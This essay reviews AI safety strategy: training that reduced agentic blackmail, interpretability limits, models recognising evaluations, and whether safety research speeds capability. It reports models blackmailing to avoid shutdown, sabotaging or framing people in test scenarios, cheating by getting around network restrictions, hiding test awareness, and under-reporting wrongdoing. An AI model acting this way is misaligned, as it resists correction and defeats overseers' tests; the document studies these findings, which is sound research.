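*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from Anthropic, which defends building leading AI models partly because it thinks safety research needs them. The year before, the company's researchers had found that models from many developers, including Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. The Claude 4 models' safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the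 scenario the model acts on its own and uses tools such as email. Without relevant training, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

The team then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

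| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About as much of the same, with the AI also giving ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens with ethical reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The advice data looks much less like the test than the other data does, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios similar to the test. It also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on similar scenarios had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more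 often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

The content of the training data mattered a great deal. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the team skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a test on a smaller model, such gains survived reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

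This is good evidence for parallel development. Without a model to test, researchers probably couldn't have worked out that three million tokens of advice would do so much. But the team admits that it doesn't fully understand why several of the methods work, and it has no systematic evidence on how well they scale to more capable models. It can measure whether training has carried over only after the fact, while a safety theory would let it predict this in advance.

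Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many variants and found that the obvious one, training on examples close to the test, also generalised poorly.

### Looking inside the network

A finished network should also help because researchers can read every number in it. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers do. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hard this has been. Researchers first looked for single artificial neurons that stood for single concepts and didn't find them. In 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons, including one in a tiny network that seemed to stand for God. By 2024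 and 2025 the method was failing on real language models. Different teams produced different maps of the same AI, and the "God" combination might respond to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

Several leading researchers have since lowered their ambitions. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind was giving up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of methods it could check against a concrete task. Lindsey's update reports that Anthropic has also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms.

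Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks this work is important but isn't a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would be far from enough to predict what the whole network will do.

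Researchers with direct access to the system have therefore not yet gained the understanding that a theory-first group wants before it builds. They have developed some useful tools, though, and one of these tools has revealed a serious problem with testing.

### Models that recognise tests

Critics of parallel development argue that lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and that people may find this out only when a system is too strong to correct. The developers partly agree. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

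Some failures don't depend much on capability. UK AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and found that all of them cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. The stronger models didn't cheat more than the weaker ones, and the institute thinks how a developer trains a model matters more. Researchers could reasonably hope that a fix for this would also work on somewhat stronger models, but checking whether it has worked may be harder. When the institute asked the models about their behaviour, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, and they often cheated without writing any reasoning about it.

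The problem of models recognizing tests is more likely to get worse as capability grows, because a smarter model is better at detecting that something looks artificial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research, which none of them did. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned in writing first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

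They also tried to make the simulation more realistic. They took ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own work, ran them again in the simulation and asked the models to tell the real records from the simulated ones. The models did little better than chance, with the best right 62% of the time. But the models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because so much was at stake in them. More realistic tools won't solve this, because developers rarely give today's models an opportunity to do something catastrophic, so a model that gets one has good reason to suspect a test.

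UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, in 297 scenarios. It again found no spontaneous sabotage, and again every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. If all 297 scenarios were fair samples of real behaviour, zero cases would put the true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if a model recognised 80% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its real tendencies, only about 59 scenarios would be informative, and the limit would rise to 5%. If it recognised all of them, we would learn nothing from the result about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

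By November 2026 the problem was interfering with the institute's own research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), UK AISI researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its results. They were investigating a security incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Asked whether the person maintaining a software project was real, Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was a planted part of the test, when in fact the maintainer was a real person with no connection to it. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that would make it acceptable to finish its task. A model that too readily suspects a test can therefore do real harm while treating it as imaginary.

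A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic built a tool that translates a network's internal activity into plain English and used it on Claude Opus 4.6, including in the blackmail scenario. The model gave ethical reasons for refusing to blackmail anyone. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translations described a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool found signs of test recognition in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never said it recognised a test. The translations may contain errors, but they make it harder to treat a newer model's perfect score on the blackmail test as proof that its training worked.

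People usually worry that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that supports this. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts.

But a later OpenAI study found a gap in the other direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model guessed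 correctly that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of them.

So developers can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score, because they don't know in advance whether the score will be too high or too low. Models that did better on this test also tended to do better in real use. The scores are therefore useful for choosing between two models, but much less useful for deciding whether either is safe.

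Developers can rely more on monitoring models in real use, but that is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that let people catch an AI's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

### What theorists predicted and what they missed

Theorists predicted some of this behavior. In a 2008 paper that Goertzel and Pitt cite, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would very likely try to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals. The blackmail experiments seem to confirm this. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model's reasoning is that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its main goal, so it has to prevent the shutdown. Omohundro's argument assumed only an agent with a goal, whatever its design, and it held up for a kind of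 system that few people expected at the time.

The experiments also found that a model resisted shutdown more often under another name, and that a small amount of advice about other people's dilemmas almost stopped it from doing so. His argument explains neither result. In current models the tendency seems to come partly from imitating human writing, and training can outweigh it. The prediction could still hold for more capable systems, but these findings give developers a starting point for reducing the tendency.

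The Singularity Institute's 2010 warning that an AI with bad goals might behave well during testing has only partial support so far. Models recognise tests, and this changes their behaviour. But models that were hiding bad goals should look better in tests, and the six in OpenAI's study looked worse. They seem to have been guessing what the testers wanted, sometimes wrongly. That behaviour can be explained without a hidden plan, although the same skill would help a model that had one.

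The biggest surprise for theorists was probably how much models learn about human values from ordinary text. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* says that as late as 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The best-known systems then learned by trial and error in simulated games, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach them what people care about. Then developers began training models on human writing, and the models picked up much of that understanding as a by-product of learning to predict text.

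Some researchers have become much more optimistic as a result. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has left his job in AI safety, argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, survive and learn from their failures. He expects this to continue because progress has been smooth and he thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

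That is a claim about takeoff, and none of the training experiments tests it. Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic on its own. They also write that failures such as blackmail don't yet pose catastrophic risks, because the models aren't capable enough.

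## Does safety research also speed up capability?

Training that stops a model from blackmailing people makes it safer, and it also makes it a better product. Spillover is the gain in capability that safety research produces, either for the project that does the research or for its rivals. Because of spillover, a project can't tell from its budget how much it is adding to each side. Suppose it spends a share s of its effort on safety, and each unit of that effort yields k units of capability as a by-product. Its total contribution to capability is then

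(1 − s) + k × s.

If s is 30% and k is 0.2, the total is 0.76 rather than 0.70. A theory-first group that does only safety research still contributes 0.2, and if it publishes, every rival can use the results. The actual k surely varies a lot between topics, so the obvious response is to choose topics where it is low.

### Topics useful only for safety

In 2011 Wei Dai asked whether people interested in Friendly AI should avoid "dual use" topics, meaning those that would help equally with building an unfriendly AI. Two topics seemed to him useful only for safety: metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. Logical uncertainty, the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements you haven't yet proved or disproved, seemed dual-use. Any AI with limited computing time has to do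 something like that, whatever its goals. He thought decision theory was dual-use to a lesser extent. Researchers could study dual-use topics in secret, but he expected the results to leak quickly.

In a later discussion, Dai pointed out that it is hard to know beforehand whether a problem is safe to work on, and hard to stop once the research has momentum. He had come to worry about decision theory and was having trouble stopping even his own work on it. The topics also lead into one another. Basing an AI's goals on human preferences requires understanding what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. And as a field grows, it attracts people who want to publish to build academic reputations.

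By 2012 this had become a dispute about whether open research on Friendly AI does more harm than good. Dai thought it made unfriendly AI more likely to come first, which would ruin humanity's chances of building a Friendly AI later, for instance after uploading or some other technology had produced more able researchers. Vladimir Nesov agreed that the research might raise the risk within any given number of years. But he cared about whether humanity would ever get a Friendly AI, and he put the chance of that at about 5% if people did the research before uploading arrived and 3% if they didn't.

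They seem to have disagreed mainly about how likely the later attempt was to succeed. Suppose that early research directly adds two percentage points to the chance of success, but also adds d to the chance that unfriendly AI arrives before anyone can make the later attempt. If the later attempt would succeed with probability q, the research also lowers the chance of success by d × q. It then does net harm only if d is above 67% when q is 3%, or above 7% when q is 30%. Nesov thought the later attempt was nearly hopeless too, because somebody could use the same new technology to produce an unfriendly AI very fast.

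Nesov wanted the research to start in the open and move to a closed project later. He thought an open effort could develop enough theory to work out what the closed project should do and to convince talented young mathematicians to join it. Dai replied that people would have to stop encouraging open research well before the closed project began, because the open community would keep going by itself.

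The history of logical uncertainty suggests that sorting topics in advance is difficult. MIRI worked out a theory called logical induction and checked carefully that it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, observed that machine learning researchers weren't using it. The topic Dai had been most suspicious of had produced little spillover into capability by then, while a method he didn't mention was later used in the most popular AI product in the world.

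### Safety relative to capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general idea differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky described a similar idea in 2001, which he called selective support. For AI, Bostrom's idea implies that we should judge a piece of research by how it changes safety relative to capability. The total amount of safety work is a poor guide, because some of it may lead to dangerous systems sooner.

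Suppose that making AGI safe takes 100 units of work, that researchers complete 8 units a year, and that AGI is 12 years away. They will have finished 96 units when AGI arrives. Then somebody finds a result worth 5 extra units, which would be enough to finish the job. But the result also helps AI developers, and AGI arrives a year sooner. The total is then 5 + 11 × 8 = 93 units, which is 7 units short instead of 4. At this rate, a result worth x units that brings AGI forward by y years helps only if x is greater than 8y.

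Nate Soares of MIRI takes this further in *A note about differential technological development*. He occasionally heard researchers say that their work advanced capability but advanced alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) even more, and he thought most such work did more harm than good. In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish all four. A project that completes 100 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, so none of the four tasks can be finished in time. This is true even though the project did 10% of the safety work and used up only 8% of the remaining time.

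If AGI were 40 years away, the same two years would do no harm in this model. The answer therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows. A commenter on Soares's note warned that people will tend to conclude that their own work is good on balance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) confirms that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In its model, going slowly also adds danger, because some of the danger builds up with every month that a system of a given capability exists. An earlier arrival therefore has some benefit there, whereas it is purely a loss in the two calculations above.

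Tools that help both safety and capability research raise the same problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers what happens if AI speeds up both. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so it may also be harder to accelerate. If it is, giving both fields the same tools could do net harm.

### Learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. In the standard version, a model produces several answers to the same request and people compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

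Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as safety research. He expected it to cause problems in very capable systems, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to study fixes. But most researchers at the time thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few cared what would go wrong later. OpenAI applied the method to language models in a project it completed in 2019. Christiano's team then refined it until it seemed ready for production, and some of its members began using it in products. He left at the start of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

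Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that the work had still been worth doing. Researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems, and a working system lets them test their predictions about how it will fail. RLHF also shares many ingredients with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

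He also thought the spillover was small, because companies could have got nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. He guessed he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days over four years.

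Withholding the method would also have had drawbacks. If people underestimate what AI can do, progress is slower until they find out and more abrupt afterward. Christiano said that delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters will hate taxes more.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and so was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. He reasoned that investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion and could easily have been 50% higher or lower, with about half of this variation due to which products succeeded. Product success could therefore have changed investment by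 $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that.

Christiano first rejected the figure, but was probably happy to accept it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He thought an increase of 2–5% might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer, because much of the new money would go directly toward building AGI and because Google and Microsoft had begun to race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which on his figures means that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

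They also disagreed about what companies would have done without RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and an earlier one trained to imitate highly rated answers, and these suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and let people discover how good language models had become. A commenter who had tried both kinds of model in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better from the day it came out. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which the blogger Gwern had guessed was trained without RLHF. Habryka considered Sydney too erratic to be a viable product. Christiano replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because Gwern was guessing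 about how Microsoft trained it.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but his own argument that others would have developed RLHF reduces the benefit as well as the harm. The remaining benefit is the head start on harder problems, but Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others for a few years and spent the time on methods that work at a smaller scale.

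The spillover still looks modest when measured in time. In the example with 100 units of safety work, eight weeks are worth about 1.2 units, and practical experience with RLHF was quite plausibly worth more than that. But this measure leaves out Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT brought large and less careful companies into the race and so made regulation harder.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argued more broadly that practical alignment work is accelerationist, because it makes AI more attractive to investors and governments. He admired Christiano's honesty but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten superintelligence. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, added that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not it escapes human control. If so, an AI that does exactly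 what its users want could still be catastrophic, and success at alignment would bring such an AI closer.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, replaced his earlier distinction between topics with one between legible and illegible problems. A problem is legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough to refuse to deploy an AI until it is solved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, for which leaders would not delay deployment. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making illegible problems legible is the most useful work.

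Dai's argument only works if leaders wait. One commenter expected competition to make them deploy a system even if they could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. In that case, solving the problem would be well worth doing, because it would reduce the danger without changing the deployment date. A milder version of the argument doesn't depend on leaders waiting. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research, so alignment difficulties may hold capability back.

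### Capability that looks like safety

Conversely, more capable models score better on many safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they checked whether ranking the models by capability gave the same order as ranking them by each safety benchmark. In the table, 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse, and a higher safety score always means a safer model.

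| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
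| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called safetywashing.

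The choice of metric can greatly change how closely a safety property appears to track capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ranking language models by Brier score, a common measure of calibration that also rewards accuracy, gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. When the models were ranked by root mean square calibration error instead, the correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%.

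Given these correlations, a project can't measure its safety effort by safety scores, because it may count the same work twice. The correlations don't show that safety research causes gains in capability, however. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. Dai gave similar advice in 2011, but Ren and colleagues wanted to identify the topics by measurement, because they had found that plausible arguments were bad at predicting which benchmarks would track capability. They also called alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research, but their evidence for that is much weaker, because their study has no benchmark for a problem such as keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself.

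The models of 2024 are now old, but newer studies also find that safety scores are often hard to separate from capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same thing, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the more capable models did worse. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did clearly measure something separate, but models that did well on them tended to refuse harmless requests too.

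The benchmarks that don't track capability don't measure a single quality either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses such benchmarks from the 2024 study and finds that most barely correlate with one another. Only the three tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, clearly correlate.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that among models acting as agents, those with more academic knowledge were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60). They were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. This weakened to −0.16 when the researchers included 40 models, so it may not be a real trend. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests that developers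 have a good deal of control over safety independently of capability. This finding fits UK AISI's view that how a company trains its models influences cheating more than their capability does.

### Keeping results private

A group that fears spillover can also do the research without publishing it. Under a policy MIRI adopted in 2018, most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

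MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts such as "optimization" and what it means to aim an AI at a goal. Soares explained the risk with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It shows how large an error might be but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it would be harmless. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. One of MIRI's aims was to find new foundations for optimization that would be as widely applicable as those of current machine learning but easier to understand and align, and AI developers might well be interested in that.

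Soares had reasons for the policy besides spillover. Researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might help capability, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they could have an idea first and decide later whether to release it. Soares also believed half-finished insights were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

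He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less outside feedback, have less to show donors, and find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers. Keeping secrets would also be a social and practical burden, and other safety researchers would lose the benefit of MIRI's insights.

The policy's visible drawbacks were moderate. The fundraiser MIRI launched that November raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without the policy. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since the previous fundraiser and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. At least one researcher who joined from an internship at OpenAI announced that his work would remain public by default, so the policy left room for exceptions. The harm from losing outside feedback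 is much harder to estimate, because outsiders would have to see the unpublished work to know which mistakes they could have caught.

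## Should safety work be done now or left for later researchers and AI systems?

Delaying safety research avoids spillover, because research that nobody has done yet can't help a rival. Better reasons to wait are that later researchers will know more about the systems they have to make safe, there will probably be more researchers, and AI may do much of the work. But safety theory may consist largely of steps that must be done in order, in which case a project that starts late could run out of time however many people it hires.

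### Research that can't be hurried

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stands for Friendly AI), Yudkowsky (2013) called this property serial depth and thought it was the most likely reason for humanity to fail. He thought safety theory was more mathematical than capability work and depended more on insights that build on one another, whereas people could put together an unsafe AI from many separate pieces. An unsafe AI would probably also gain more from computing power than a safe one. A richer world has more researchers and computers, so it reaches unsafe AI sooner and leaves theorists less time.

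Suppose the safety theory takes 20 years however many people work on it, because its steps must be done in order, while capability takes 10,000 researcher-years of work that any number of people can share. With 500 capability researchers, both finish after 20 years. With 1,000, the AI arrives after ten years, when the theory is half done. If the number of capability researchers starts at 500 and grows with the economy, the AI arrives after about 18 years at 1% annual growth and a little under 15 years at 4%.

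Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish his ideas for raising economic growth, such as a network of robotic electric cars. But he wasn't proposing to sabotage the economy. He thought that anything he could do would have a tiny effect and that many such attempts would be risky.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied that growth should make research less parallel. If an economy grows and its population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence work that several would have done in parallel, and gets further before a successor has to learn the subject from scratch. Technologies such as robotic cars and better coffee lids also save people time, which gives theorists more hours to think.

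The example shows where the two disagree. Let growth multiply the number of capability researchers by n and everybody's speed by v. Capability then takes 20/(n × v) years and the theory takes 20/v years, so the share of the theory that is finished when the AI arrives is

(20/(n × v)) / (20/v) = 1/n.

Faster growth speeds up safety and capability work equally, so only the number of researchers matters. Yudkowsky is right if growth brings more people into AI, but if it works as Grace described, neither kind of work gains on the other. The AI industry has hired a great many people since 2013, but it did so because AI began to make money, and general economic growth had little to do with it.

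Paul Christiano objected on different grounds, saying that the argument depends on five claims: (1) whether AI is friendly is the main thing that determines how well the future goes; (2) this happens fairly soon, with relevant work already under way; (3) a theory of stable goals decides the outcome; (4) the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth; and (5) slightly more growth this year makes a noticeable difference to how parallel AI work is. He gave each claim less than even odds and all five together less than 1%. He also expected the benefits of growth to outweigh any such harm many times over, because growth speeds up the things people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world should therefore go through fewer wars before it reaches advanced AI.

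Yudkowsky answered that splitting nearly anything into enough steps can make it look improbable, even the moon landing. He thought the claim about timing was irrelevant and the two claims about theory were the same claim. He gave the remaining three odds of 5:1 to 10:1, 2:1 to 4:1, and at least 10:1. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 50–65%, which is well above 1% but too low for a firm conclusion. He conceded that the debate had made him question it.

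In the same discussion, Wei Dai gave a version that doesn't depend on serial depth. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 units and gets 1 a year. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, unsafe AI arrives after about 36 years. Friendly AI has reached 100 of its 2,000 units by then in either case, so growth doesn't reduce its progress. But growth removes about 64 years in which something else, such as a social movement that took the problem seriously, could have changed the odds.

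No project controls economic growth, but the point about sequence matters for planning because a project can raise money and hire people later but can't recover lost years. Nobody knows how much of safety theory has to be done in sequence. MIRI's 2013 paper on tiling agents left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski sketched results for it only about 12 years later. The delay may mean that the work was sequential, but so few people worked on the problem that a shortage of researchers could explain it just as well. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that mathematicians have ways, such as peer review, to divide up work that seems sequential, and that they have explored new areas quite quickly.

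### What to do early

Toby Ord considered the timing question more broadly, for work on risks that threaten humanity's whole future, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He identified five effects that change the value of an hour's work depending on when it is done.

| Effect | Why timing matters | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant problems poorly and may work on the wrong one, or on something others would have done anyway | Later work |
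| Course setting | A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens | Earlier work |
| Self-improvement | Skills, influence and better organisation pay off for years | Earlier work |
| Growth | Invested money and new recruits bring in more money and more recruits | Earlier work |
| Serial depth | Some stages can't start until others end, like the floors of a skyscraper | Earlier work |

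Four of the five favour early work, but mostly not early research. Nearsightedness most reduces the value of specific technical work, which Ord thought could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later. It matters much less for money, political influence and committed people, because these can be directed at whatever turns out to matter. An early hour spent on recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of work later. In a survey of AI experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so Ord assumed he had 25 to 35 years. He advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the research on specific risks to the decades after that.

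He made exceptions. Some early research is necessary to find out whether a risk is real and which parts of it matter. Some helps make the subject academically respectable, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will lose its members. Too much recruiting can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, or how much of the work must be done in sequence. His examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. If that is right for safety theory, his plan leaves plenty of time. But if the theory needs 20 years of sequential work and AI is 25 years away, spending ten years on preparation leaves only 15 for the theory, and the extra recruits can't make up the other five.

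Ord's worry about nearsightedness has held up well, since much of the theory from around 2013 assumed an AI with a written goal, and the networks that companies later built don't have one. His timetable was less accurate. By the time the decade of preparation ended in 2024, ChatGPT had been out for more than a year and the companies were racing each other.

### An unknown deadline

Ord planned around a median date, while Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what should change if the date is very uncertain. His answer depends on diminishing returns. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on safety, so one more year of work will add little. If it comes soon, only the people already working on safety can help, so each of them matters more.

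He compared two cases, AI within 20 years ("soon") and AI in the 50 years after that ("later"). Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. An extra unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done by the deadline. The value of work aimed at "soon" relative to work aimed at "later" is

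(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of each case, and n accounts for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for the early deadline was about three times as valuable, although his colleagues thought that deadline less than a quarter as likely.

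The first model leaves out Ord's point that work now can bring in more work later. A second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that safety work grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Relevance and future totals then no longer affect the result, and the third ratio compares the amounts of past work aimed at each case. Its median was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so in this model work for the later deadline is about 50% more valuable.

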